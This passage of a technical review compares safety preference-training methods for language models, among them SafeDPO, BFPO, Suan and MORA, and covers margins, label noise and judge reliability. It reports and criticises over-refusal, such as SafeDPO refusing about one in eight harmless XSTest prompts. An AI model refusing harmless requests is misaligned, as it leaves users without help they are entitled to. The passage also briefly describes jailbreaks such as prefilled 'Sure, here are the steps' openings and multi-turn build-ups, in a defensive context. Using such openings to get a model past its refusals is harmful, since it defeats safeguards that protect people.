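SafeDPO's rule is cruder than the weighting in C-DPO, which flips a label only if the gap in harm is large enough compared with the gap in helpfulness. SafeDPO ranks a nearly useless safe response above a very useful one that barely counts as unsafe. It also treats all unsafe responses alike, so training gives the model no direct signal about which harms are worse.

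### The safety margin

Swapping changes which response wins, but a swapped pair starts with the same weight as any other. SafeDPO therefore adds a margin $\Delta$ to pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and the average is over the edited pairs. When the winner is safe and the loser unsafe, $h_l - h_w$ is 1, so the implicit reward gap must exceed $\Delta$ before the pair counts as well learned. When both are safe, $h_l - h_w$ is 0, so there is no margin.

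Kim and colleagues used $\Delta = 10$ for their main results. At the start of training, this gives a mixed pair a weight of 0.99995 instead of 0.5. The weight falls to one half only when the implicit reward gap reaches 10. At $\beta = 0.1$, this requires the ratio of the safe response's probability to the unsafe one's to grow by a factor of $e^{100}$. Modest changes to many tokens can produce a factor this large. For example, if the safe response's probability stayed the same and the unsafe response had 200 tokens, each of those tokens would need to become about 40% less likely.

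Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the optimal model. At the optimum, unsafe responses have zero probability, so the gap between a safe and an unsafe response is infinite, and subtracting a margin of 10 leaves it infinite.

Real training never gets there, though. When the number of updates is limited, a larger margin means more of them go toward separating safe responses from unsafe ones, so a developer cannot use the theorem to predict what the margin will do in practice. In the experiments, safety stayed high with margins from 0 to 20, but a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness. Kim and colleagues explain that with a very large margin the weight stays near 1, so training keeps suppressing the unsafe response at full strength. This continued suppression can make a model's text degenerate.

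### Does the swap or the margin do the work?

Kim and colleagues added the same margin to the other DPO variants, so the margin's effect can be separated from that of the edited labels. The table shows the harmless ratio on PKU prompts, measured with the cost model.

| Training pairs | No margin | Margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Helpfulness labels, unsafe winners deleted | 50.5% | 62.1% |
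| Safety labels | 76.8% | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO's edited pairs | – | 97.2% |

The second and fourth rows are the cleanest comparison. Both datasets exclude pairs of two unsafe responses and keep every pair with a safe winner. They differ only in the pairs where the unsafe response was more helpful, which deletion removes and SafeDPO swaps. With the same margin, swapping these pairs instead of deleting them raises the harmless ratio from 62.1% to 97.2%.

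The margin also helps. It added 17 points to the model trained on safety labels and brought it within four points of SafeDPO, although Kim and colleagues describe the margin's effect on the other variants as modest. The small gap makes sense because safety labels already favour the safe response in a mixed pair. SafeDPO's advantage over that model is mainly in helpfulness, with a score of 4.9 against 3.4 on a scale that puts the SFT model at 0 and the helpful-only model at 10. When both responses are safe, SafeDPO ranks them by helpfulness instead of by safety.

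Kim and colleagues reported that SafeDPO without a margin was about as safe and helpful as Safe RLHF. Other groups had less success with similar labels. In 2024, Xu and colleagues dropped the pairs of two unsafe responses from their safety-first data, which in effect applied SafeDPO's labelling rule without a margin. DPO on that data reached 80.8%. Liang and colleagues' DPO baseline followed a similar rule and was clearly less harmless than Safe RLHF by GPT-4o's ratings. The base models, settings and judges differ, so these results do not isolate the effect of the margin, but they are a reason not to expect 97% from the labelling rule alone.

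### How safe is the resulting model?

| Method | PKU prompts (cost model) | PKU prompts (GPT-4) | XSTest unsafe prompts (GPT-5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with unsafe winners deleted | 49.8% | 58.7% | 26.5% |
| P-SACPO | 85.5% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |

SafeDPO had the highest harmless ratio on all three measures, but it also refused more harmless prompts than the others. The cost model classified 25 of SafeDPO's 798 responses to PKU prompts as unsafe, while GPT-4 classified none as unsafe. By the cost model's labels, the SFT model gave unsafe responses to 435 of the prompts, and SafeDPO gave safe responses to 411 of those 435. SafeDPO gave an unsafe response to only one prompt that the SFT model had answered safely.

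The result was stable across model sizes, with between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses safe for five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Training the language model took about 23 minutes, compared with more than nine hours for Safe RLHF on the same hardware. The comparison with SACPO and P-SACPO is less controlled, because Kim and colleagues downloaded those models instead of training them from the shared SFT model.

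A model that scores 100% may still give unsafe responses some probability, unlike the theory's optimal model. Kim and colleagues sampled one response per prompt. If the true failure rate on prompts like those in XSTest were 1.5%, a test of 200 prompts would still find no failures about 5% of the time. XSTest also states its harmful requests plainly, so the result provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

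### What the theory assumes

SafeDPO's derivation assumes the safety labels are correct. When a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response, the safety labels alone determine which one is preferred, so errors in them can do more damage than in ordinary DPO.

SafeDPO's rule for dropping pairs can make this worse. In PKU-SafeRLHF, both responses were unsafe in about 82% of the pairs that Kumar and colleagues examined. Suppose a random 5% of the safety labels in such a dataset were wrong. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 822 would have two unsafe responses, and SafeDPO should drop them all. But about 78 of these would have one wrong label, so SafeDPO would keep them and treat a harmful response in each as a safe winner. At most 161 of the other 178 pairs would be correctly labelled mixed pairs. About a third of the pairs that receive the safety margin would then have a harmful winner.

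This is an illustration, and the smaller edition that Kim and colleagues used may contain fewer pairs of unsafe responses. Real mistakes also tend to involve borderline responses, which do less damage. The 78 pairs need not include any refusals, so they would not directly train the model to stop refusing, but they would still make a harmful answer more likely, and the margin would apply at full strength.

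*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) tested noisy labels by flipping up to 40% of the preferences during safety training. DPO's win rate fell sharply as the share of flipped labels rose. The most robust method took its training signal from an external reward model instead of the corrupted labels. SafeDPO may respond differently, because the test flipped preferences rather than safety labels. But the results do show a drawback of removing the reward model, since DPO then has no second source to correct a bad label.

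The second assumption is that the reference model has at least some chance, $\delta$, of responding safely to every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this mild because a refusal is always possible. Their proof supports them as far as the optimum is concerned. It replaces the infinite penalty with a finite one, $C$, and shows that the optimal model gives unsafe responses at most a share $\epsilon$ of the time if

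$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

With rewards that span 10 points, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the required penalty is 10.7 if the reference model responds safely half the time. If it responds safely one time in a million, the penalty rises only to 12.1.

Training is much less reliable than this formula suggests. If a model almost never refuses, lowering the probability of one harmful answer may mostly raise the probability of another, through the squeezing effect Ren and Sutherland described. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO produced a much safer model when it followed SFT on the dataset's safe responses. Kim and colleagues always fine-tuned on the PKU data first, so they did not test SafeDPO on a model that rarely responds safely.

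The conclusion that unsafe responses disappear also depends on which responses the pairs cover. SafeDPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on responses in the dataset, so it can allow the same kind of bad solution as in Xu and colleagues' counterexample. SafeDPO also keeps pairs in which both responses are refusals, because both are safe. Razin and colleagues found that such pairs could make refusing less likely.

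### Can theory or the type of harm set the margin?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, call SafeDPO's margin a heuristic and derive it another way, by subtracting a fixed penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response. Applied to the original helpfulness labels, this leads to SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta = C$. The margin then penalizes harm much as $\lambda$ does in the combined reward, except that every unsafe response gets the same penalty. In the shoe example, the deceptive answer is two points more helpful than the refusal, so a penalty above 2 would make the refusal better overall.

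This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' proof that the margin does not affect the optimum, because the two results concern different labels. With the original labels, a larger penalty changes the best model. After the swap, the safe response wins every mixed pair, so the best model already excludes unsafe responses. The derivation therefore does not fully explain the practical version of SafeDPO, which combines the margin with swapped labels. BSO's practical version uses the same swapping and dropping because a very large $C$ makes training unstable.

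BSO also uses a new loss. In SafeDPO, a pair's weight cannot exceed 1, however badly the model ranks the pair, whereas in BSO the weight keeps growing as the ranking gets worse, which puts more emphasis on mixed pairs. At the preferred settings, the printed formula gives a mixed pair an initial weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe responses. A cap on the size of each update keeps this from ruining the model, but when a batch contains a mixed pair, the model would at first learn almost entirely from that pair. This may be why BSO works only in a narrow range of settings. Safety fell once $C$ reached 40, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed when Nguyen and colleagues made the weights grow faster.

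With the right settings, BSO was both safer and more helpful than SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF on two models, but both were small (0.5 and 3 billion parameters). Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that BSO inherits any noise or bias in the safety labels.

A single margin can also leave a model less safe on some types of harm than on others. If one category makes up 5% of the prompts and the model responds unsafely to 60% of those, it could still be 97% safe overall. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) treat each category of harm as a separate constraint with its own margin. Each margin tightens while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and relaxes as the model improves. They compared *Cat-DPO* with six other methods on two models, and it reduced the gap between the safest and least safe categories. The method needs reliable category labels as well as safety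 labels, and enough examples of each harm to set its margin.

### One ranking for helpfulness and safety

Bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO), from Zhang and colleagues, also merges the two kinds of label, but it does not discard pairs of unsafe responses. It ranks all responses in a single order, with helpful and safe responses first, then unhelpful but safe ones, then harmful and unhelpful ones, and harmful but helpful ones last. In the paper's example about heroin, the best response advises against using it and suggests professional help. A brief warning ranks second, a short remark about injecting third, and detailed instructions for buying the drug last.

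BFPO turns this order into a target for each pair. Let $y_1$ be the more helpful response and $y_2$ the less helpful one, and let $s$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The target is

$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_2 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ shifts all the targets by the same amount. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the four possible pairs have these targets:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target | Effect of training |
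|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 | Strongly favours the more helpful response |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 | Favours the more helpful response |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | Favours the less helpful response |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 | Strongly favours the less helpful response |

In the third case, BFPO trains the model to prefer the vague smuggling plan to the detailed one. SafeDPO would provide no training signal from that pair, and helpful-only DPO would train the model to prefer the detailed plan.

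The loss is the squared distance between the model's current preference and the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BFPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. At $\tau = 0.1$ and a target of 1, the loss is lowest when the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is about 22,000 times what it was in the reference model. If training pushes the ratio higher than that, the loss rises, and further training brings the ratio back down. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the ratio grows.

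Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this loss has the same solution as reinforcement learning on a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. In a product, unlike in a weighted sum, the value of extra helpfulness depends on how safe the response is.

Experiments with Mistral-7B suggest that the squared loss matters more than the ranking. Identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier method, also uses a squared loss, but with the same target for every pair.

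| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed data | 39.7% | 14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on several rewards | 64.9% | 10.8 |
| IPO | 89.8% | 13.2 |
| BFPO | 95.2% | 13.3 |

BFPO's harmless ratio was 55 points higher than DPO's on the mixed data, but IPO's was 50 points higher than DPO's without any joint ranking. The ranking may therefore account for only about five of the 55 points. IPO's lead over DPO might depend on the settings, because *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) found that DPO made its models much safer and IPO only marginally safer.

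BFPO can also repair a model after preference training. Zhang and colleagues report that further training on just 1,500 red-teaming prompts made an already aligned model 13% more harmless while preserving its helpfulness.

### Training the refusal directly

All the methods so far compare two responses, so the loss can fall even if the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the harmful answer's probability falls faster.

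Suppose a model gives a particular refusal and a particular harmful answer 10% of the time each. Training reduces the refusal to 5% and the harmful answer to 0.001%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.36, so by this measure the model has improved. But it now gives that refusal half as often, and the probability lost from both responses has gone to other responses, some of which may be harmful.

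The dual-objective method, which Zhao and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, replaces this comparison with two separate terms. One lowers the probability of harmful answers. The other trains the model to produce the refusal, even after a harmful answer has begun:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x,\; \text{first } k \text{ tokens of } y_{\text{harmful}})\big]$$

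This term has the same form as the SFT loss. In the example above, with no harmful opening added, it would rise from 2.3 to 3.0 as the refusal's probability halved, so training would counteract this drop in probability. The term approaches its minimum of zero only when the model is almost certain to refuse.

The partial harmful answer protects against attackers who write the opening words of the model's reply. Lu and colleagues noted that the first token largely determines whether a response will be safe, so an opening such as "Sure, here are the steps" gets the model past the point where it would normally refuse. DPO makes the later tokens of a harmful answer less likely, but it does not teach the model what to write instead. The refusal term gives the model an example of stopping partway and declining.

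Zhao and colleagues also developed a version that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. They report that their approach made models more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak, including prefilled openings, adversarial suffixes and conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns.

The refusal term was designed to strengthen refusals, not to protect them during helpfulness training, but a developer could in principle add it to a DPO run on helpful-only labels. The term would penalise any loss of refusals on the harmful prompts it includes, which the DPO loss cannot do without suitable pairs. Its protection on other prompts would depend on how well refusals generalise, and weighting the term heavily could make the model refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

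### Keeping good responses likely

Suan tackles the same weakness without a separate refusal dataset. Cherednichenko and Klypa designed its gradient first and then worked out the matching loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y \in \{y_w,\,y_l\}} \log\cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

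The first part compares the two responses' actual probabilities rather than how much they have changed since training began. If the model already gives a refusal $e^{10}$ times as often as the harmful answer, the pair's starting weight in Suan is about 0.00002 at $\tau = 1$. In DPO the same pair would start at 0.5, and SafeDPO's margin would raise that close to 1.

The second part penalises any rise or fall in either response's probability from its reference value. If training starts to make the preferred refusal less likely, this part pushes the refusal's probability back up.

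Cherednichenko and Klypa compared the methods on models from eight families. Models trained with DPO and SafeDPO resisted harmful requests well, but they refused more harmless prompts and gave lower-quality responses. When Gemma 2 was trained, the probability of the preferred responses dropped markedly under both methods, but not under Suan. Suan made models nearly as safe as DPO did, without the loss of quality.

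In this comparison, plain DPO was about as safe as SafeDPO, whereas Kim and colleagues found a large gap with helpful-only labels. The results probably differ because plain DPO was trained here on pairs that already favoured safe responses. SafeDPO's relabelling helps most when the original labels favour harmful responses.

A wide implicit reward gap between the two responses does not guarantee safety either. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of the dual-objective method, split a sample of PKU-SafeRLHF into two halves. In one half, the model could predict both responses in each pair about equally well from the prompt. The other half contained unbalanced pairs. Training on the unbalanced half produced larger implicit reward gaps, but the Mistral model trained on the balanced half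 scored 4 points higher on XSTest. This is another reason to judge a margin by the responses a model writes rather than by how well it separates its training pairs.

### Who should write the refusals?

The *Index SLM Technical Report*, from the Chinese video company Bilibili, compares two sources of refusals used to train a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model. In both cases, the rejected response was the SFT model's own answer to an unsafe request. The preferred response either came from a collection of human-written refusals or was a refusal the SFT model wrote when a system prompt told it to decline.

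The team chose the model's own refusals because the human-written ones inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. Training a model to produce unfamiliar text has to change its wording and style as well as its decision to refuse, and those changes can spread to other prompts. When the refusal is already in the model's own words, training mainly has to change the decision. The report gives no figures for the comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

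The same technique could improve SafeDPO, which drops any pair in which both responses are unsafe and so gets no training signal from it. A developer could instead use the SFT model to write a refusal, check that it is safe, and pair it with one of the unsafe responses. For a dataset like the one Kumar and colleagues examined, this would turn most of the discarded pairs into direct training against harmful answers.

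But training a model on its own refusals does not always work. Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, the small Brazilian-Portuguese model, was also trained this way and refused none of the harmful requests held out from training.

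## What do the safeguards cost, and can the scores be trusted?

SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses to XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, but it refused about one in eight of the harmless ones. No other method that Kim and colleagues tested refused more than 4% of them. These figures include partial refusals, and GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Number out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
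| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 0 |
| DPO with unsafe winners deleted | 0.4% | 1 |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 3 |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 6 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 8 |
| DPO on safety labels | 4.0% | 10 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 31 |

Compared with P-SACPO, SafeDPO responded safely to 31 more of the unsafe prompts and refused 28 more of the safe ones. The refusal rates between 1.2% and 4% differ by at most seven prompts, so their order means little. All of these refusal rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because XSTest's safe prompts were written to resemble dangerous ones.

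SafeDPO advised a user who asked how to kill a Python process to contact an IT professional. When asked how to crush an empty soda can, it warned the user not to try without an adult's instruction. Kim and colleagues suspect that the words "kill" and "crush" triggered this caution. XSTest counts SafeDPO's refusal to give Princess Leia's private email address as a mistake, but they defend it because an invented address could belong to a real person.

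### Why does a hard constraint lead to extra refusals?

In theory, SafeDPO should not make a model refuse harmless requests. Its constraint rules out only unsafe responses, so the optimal model can still explain how to stop a Python process. But a model that cannot reliably distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones can end up refusing harmless requests.

Suppose answering a borderline request is worth two points more than declining, but the answer has a probability $p$ of being unsafe. If an unsafe answer carries a penalty $C$, answering pays off on average only when

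$$p < \frac{2}{C}$$

With a penalty of 4, the model should answer unless the risk exceeds 50%. With a penalty of 20, the threshold drops to 10%, and with an infinite penalty any doubt justifies declining. Kim and colleagues similarly explain that methods that limit harmfulness only on average leave some probability on answers that might be unsafe, which reduces over-refusal but lets some harm through.

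SafeDPO's training pushes a language model in the same direction as this calculation, although the model doesn't do the calculation itself. The safety margin strongly rewards caution on harmful prompts, and that caution can spread to harmless prompts that resemble them. Kim and colleagues report XSTest results for only one margin, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal a smaller margin would avoid.

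Giving one criterion absolute priority can also stop a model from learning the original preference. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) applied SafeDPO to a helpfulness dataset, using short responses in place of safe ones. People had preferred the longer response in 57% of the pairs. Before training, the model gave the preferred response an average probability of 45.4% when choosing between the two. Ordinary DPO raised this to 56.6%, while SafeDPO lowered it to 43.7%. SafeDPO's designers did not intend it for this use, and brevity matters much less than safety, but a developer whose safety labels often conflict with helpfulness could see a similar effect.

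### What did human raters find?

Kim and colleagues had three models write two responses each to 100 questions from the PKU test set. Five people labelled every response as safe or unsafe and as helpful or unhelpful. The table compares their ratings with the automatic helpfulness scores, which cover all the test prompts.

| Model | Safe (people) | Helpful (people) | Helpfulness (GPT-4, out of 10) | Helpfulness (reward model) |
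|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.0% | 86.8% | 4.25 | 0 |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | – | – | 4.32 | 10 |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% | 7.68 | 4.2 |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% | 8.14 | 4.6 |

People found the SFT model by far the most helpful of the three they rated, while both automatic judges ranked it last. The main reason is that the people and the judges used different definitions of helpfulness. Kim and colleagues told the human raters to ignore morality and personal safety. Under those instructions, the advice on hiding the abuse of a pet counted as helpful and the suggestion to calm down did not. The PKU annotators often judged such pairs the other way.

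Under the raters' definition of helpfulness, a model scores lower whenever it declines a harmful request, so the fall from 86.8% to 49.9% overstates how much help people with legitimate questions lose. SafeDPO's safety and helpfulness scores add up to 144.2%, so at least 44.2% of its responses must have been both safe and helpful. For the SFT model, that share was at most 43%. The helpfulness that SafeDPO lost was therefore in unsafe responses.

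The raters saw no responses from the model trained on helpfulness labels, so the finding that this training made the SFT model less safe comes entirely from automatic judges.

### When a judge counts safety as helpfulness

GPT-4 was told to score helpfulness on qualities such as accuracy, depth and politeness, but was not told to ignore harm. When a user asked for the best scams, the model trained on helpfulness labels described eight, and GPT-4 gave the response 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness. SafeDPO suggested investing or finding a side job instead, and scored between 8 and 10. The wording of the instructions can also change scores greatly. A Safe RLHF response that told a user not to punch a colleague scored 10 for helpfulness under one set of instructions and 1 under another.

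To reduce this effect, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare only pairs in which both responses were safe. SafeDPO's win rate on helpfulness fell from 84.5% to 62.1% against the helpfulness-trained model, and from 65.9% to 59.7% against Safe RLHF. The remaining lead is hard to interpret, because the comparison leaves out every prompt on which the other model was unsafe, and the judge may still favour a more cautious answer.

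A judge with this bias understates both how much helpfulness is lost to safeguards and how much a developer gains from helpful-only labels. GPT-4's scores put the helpfulness-trained model only 0.07 points above the SFT model, although the reward model's scores showed a large improvement. The bias does not directly affect how many refusals a study counts as lost.

### Errors in the safety scores

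A cost model can inflate the scores of a method trained against a similar model. Kim and colleagues repeated their evaluation with older PKU scoring models, which closely resemble those used to train Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF then scored higher than SafeDPO on average harmlessness, 11.8 to 7.7. With newer PKU models, SafeDPO scored higher, 6.0 to 3.6. This bias can exaggerate a safeguard's success, but it matters less for claims that refusals eroded, since DPO on helpfulness labels doesn't train against a cost model. Measured with the older cost model, the harmless ratio fell by 9.3 points after that training, in line with the earlier estimates of 8 to 10. However, both cost models were trained on PKU annotations, so they could share errors that bias the estimate in either direction.

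Random mistakes by a judge tend to make a loss of safety look smaller than it is. If a judge mislabels 10% of safe responses and 10% of unsafe ones, a true loss of 10 points appears as 8. But the mistakes are unlikely to be evenly spread. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A study could therefore miss a loss of refusals confined to subtler requests.

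Judges can agree on most responses and still leave small changes in doubt. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different companies agreed on whether the response complied unsafely in 95.2% of 250 cases. They disagreed on the other 12, and only about 20 of the 250 responses were unsafe. A reported loss of one or two points could therefore come from the choice of judge. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses judges from two model families to reduce the effect of biases shared within a family.

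Searching for standard refusal phrases is less reliable. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, a keyword detector missed most soft refusals, such as responses that deflect a request without saying "I can't". If helpfulness training makes refusals softer but no rarer, a keyword count will wrongly show a decline.

Some judges also decline to score some responses. In the evaluation of *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Claude declined to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the response, so the average covered only four, with no indication that two were missing. If a judge declines more often when a response is harmful, the remaining scores will make the model look too safe, and the study will understate any loss.

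### Errors from the design of the test

Combining correct and mistaken refusals in one score can hide a loss of safety. Suppose a model refuses 160 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and 50 of its 250 safe ones. After helpfulness training, it refuses 130 unsafe prompts and 3 safe ones. Its F1 score, the measure that Ivison and colleagues used, is 78% both times, although the model now complies with 30 more unsafe requests. F1 can also suggest a loss of safety that didn't happen, because it falls when a model starts refusing more safe prompts, even if the model still refuses every harmful request. Helpfulness training usually reduces both kinds of refusal, so F1 is more likely to hide a real loss of safety here than to suggest a false one.

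Over-refusal rates are not always comparable either. *DOG-DPO* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half a refusal instead of a full one, which would lower the earlier figure of almost 60% for Llama 2 to 48.8%.

Tests that use stored responses probably understate how much safety erodes. Liu and Yan trained a Qwen model on PKU's helpfulness preferences and compared the probabilities it gave to the two existing responses in each pair. By this measure, expected harm fell slightly, from 0.496 to 0.493. Kim and colleagues, whose models wrote new responses, found an increase in harm. The results differ partly because the studies used different models and data; in Liu and Yan's data, the preferred response had the worse safety score in only 2.5% of pairs. A test limited to two stored responses also cannot detect a shift towards a third, more harmful one.

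Most safety tests in this field use a single question with no earlier conversation, and many state the harmful request plainly. This too is likely to understate the loss of refusals. After DPO, OLMo 2 kept refusing plain requests but complied with other versions of them, and some jailbreaks work only over several turns. But single questions may exaggerate the harm from over-refusal, because someone who gets an unhelpful reply about killing a Python process can explain what they meant.

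Small or old starting models could bias the results in either direction. Kim and colleagues' SFT model already gave unsafe responses to about half of the PKU prompts, so it had few refusals to lose. A model with stronger safety training has more refusals to lose, but they may also be harder to remove, as in the earlier calculation with $\beta$. Results from Alpaca or Llama 2 therefore give a poor estimate of the loss in a current model.

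### Is the trade-off forced?

Plaut found that models which gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness, but a stronger model did well on both. A useful way to think about this comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measure the two as

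$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts each share to a position on a standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with system prompts that set different priorities. On average, $c$ was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in every model. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on $d'$. The models differed greatly in $d'$, although the three frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests per condition. So changing the system prompt mostly moves a model along its existing trade-off, whereas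 switching models can improve the trade-off.

Training can change both quantities. The next table applies the formulas to Kim and colleagues' XSTest results and counts every safe response to an unsafe prompt as a refusal. It includes the small correction Gupta and Tanwisuth use for rates of 0% and 100%.

| Method | Discrimination, $d'$ | Reluctance to refuse, $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 1.8 | 2.0 |
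| DPO with unsafe winners deleted | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| DPO on safety labels | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Safe RLHF | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| SACPO | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| P-SACPO | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| SafeDPO | 4.0 | −0.8 |

SafeDPO refused the most readily, but it also seems to have been the best at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. If it kept a $d'$ of 4.0 but became as reluctant to refuse as P-SACPO, it would respond safely to about 92% of the unsafe prompts and refuse only about 0.5% of the safe ones, beating P-SACPO on both counts. But the $d'$ of 4.0 is a fragile estimate because it depends on SafeDPO having no failures in 200 prompts. If its true failure rate were 1.5%, its $d'$ would be about 3.3, close to P-SACPO's.

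### More safety data, or better safety data?

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a "truly safe" model from an "over safe" one in *Equilibrate RLHF*. In their example, a model has to tell acetaminophen, a common painkiller, from acetomorphine, which is heroin. A model that cannot tell them apart can be safe only by refusing requests about both.

They trained two models on about 260,000 general examples mixed with different amounts of safety data. The safety test in the table has 10,000 difficult requests from the team's own search app. Ability is the average score on benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, reading and coding.

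| Safety data | Llama 3 8B, safety | Llama 3 8B, ability | Qwen2 7B, safety | Qwen2 7B, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.8% | 67.3% | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| 20,000 examples, DPO | 70.9% | 67.3% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| 60,000 examples, DPO | 77.6% | 59.8% | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| 14,000 selected examples, modified DPO | 90.2% | 67.9% | 90.8% | 80.4% |

The first 20,000 safety examples barely lowered the models' average benchmark scores. With 60,000, the average fell by 7.5 points in one model and 8.6 in the other. These benchmarks don't measure over-refusal. Both models also lost about 10 points on school mathematics problems, few of which a model is likely to refuse, so the extra safety data probably damaged other skills as well as making the models more cautious.

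Training on the selected data avoided this drawback. The data contained 10,000 prompts with explicitly harmful content, 3,000 with harmful intent but no explicit content, and 1,000 with both. Tan and colleagues also changed the DPO loss in this run to focus on the parts of each response that mattered most for safety, so the table does not separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. Supplying outside information and asking the model to check its own answer raised its safety score on explicitly harmful content from 72.9% to 90.1%, while average ability stayed around 80%. This supports their view that missing knowledge causes some of the failures.

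### Prompts that ask for two things

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues offered another explanation for the apparent ceiling on safety and helpfulness, arguing that it comes from training prompts that test only one quality. When a prompt contains only a request for bomb-making instructions, a safe response has little room to be helpful, so the model learns to be safe by giving short refusals. When they sampled responses to purely harmful prompts, more than 30% got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 did not help.

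Their method, MORA, merges a harmful request with an ordinary one. For example, a user asks how to balance the chemical equation for burning methane and then, in passing, how to make a bomb. The best response explains the equation and declines the rest. To build the training data, Huang and colleagues

1. wrote four merged versions of each pair of requests and sampled eight responses to each version;
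2. discarded versions whose responses were all safe or all unsafe;
3. scored the remaining responses for helpfulness, and kept the version with the largest gap between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one;
4. used those two responses as the winner and loser for ordinary DPO.

This produced 5,856 examples, which replaced the purely harmful prompts. The results below are for Llama 3, with UltraFeedback as the helpfulness data.

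| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| DPO on safety, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| MORA on safety, then helpfulness | 99.3% | 73.2% |
| DPO on both at once | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MORA on both at once | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA trained on both goals at once was more helpful than DPO trained on helpfulness alone and safer than DPO trained on safety alone. The fourth row also reduces an earlier uncertainty by showing that ordinary DPO lost most of its safety gain during helpfulness training, even without the later truthfulness stage.

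Merging the prompts may matter more for helpfulness than for safety. In a separate experiment with different helpfulness data, Huang and colleagues built pairs from the model's own safe and unsafe responses to unmerged prompts. Training with DPO on both goals then gave 99.5% harmless responses but a helpfulness win rate of only 54.4%.

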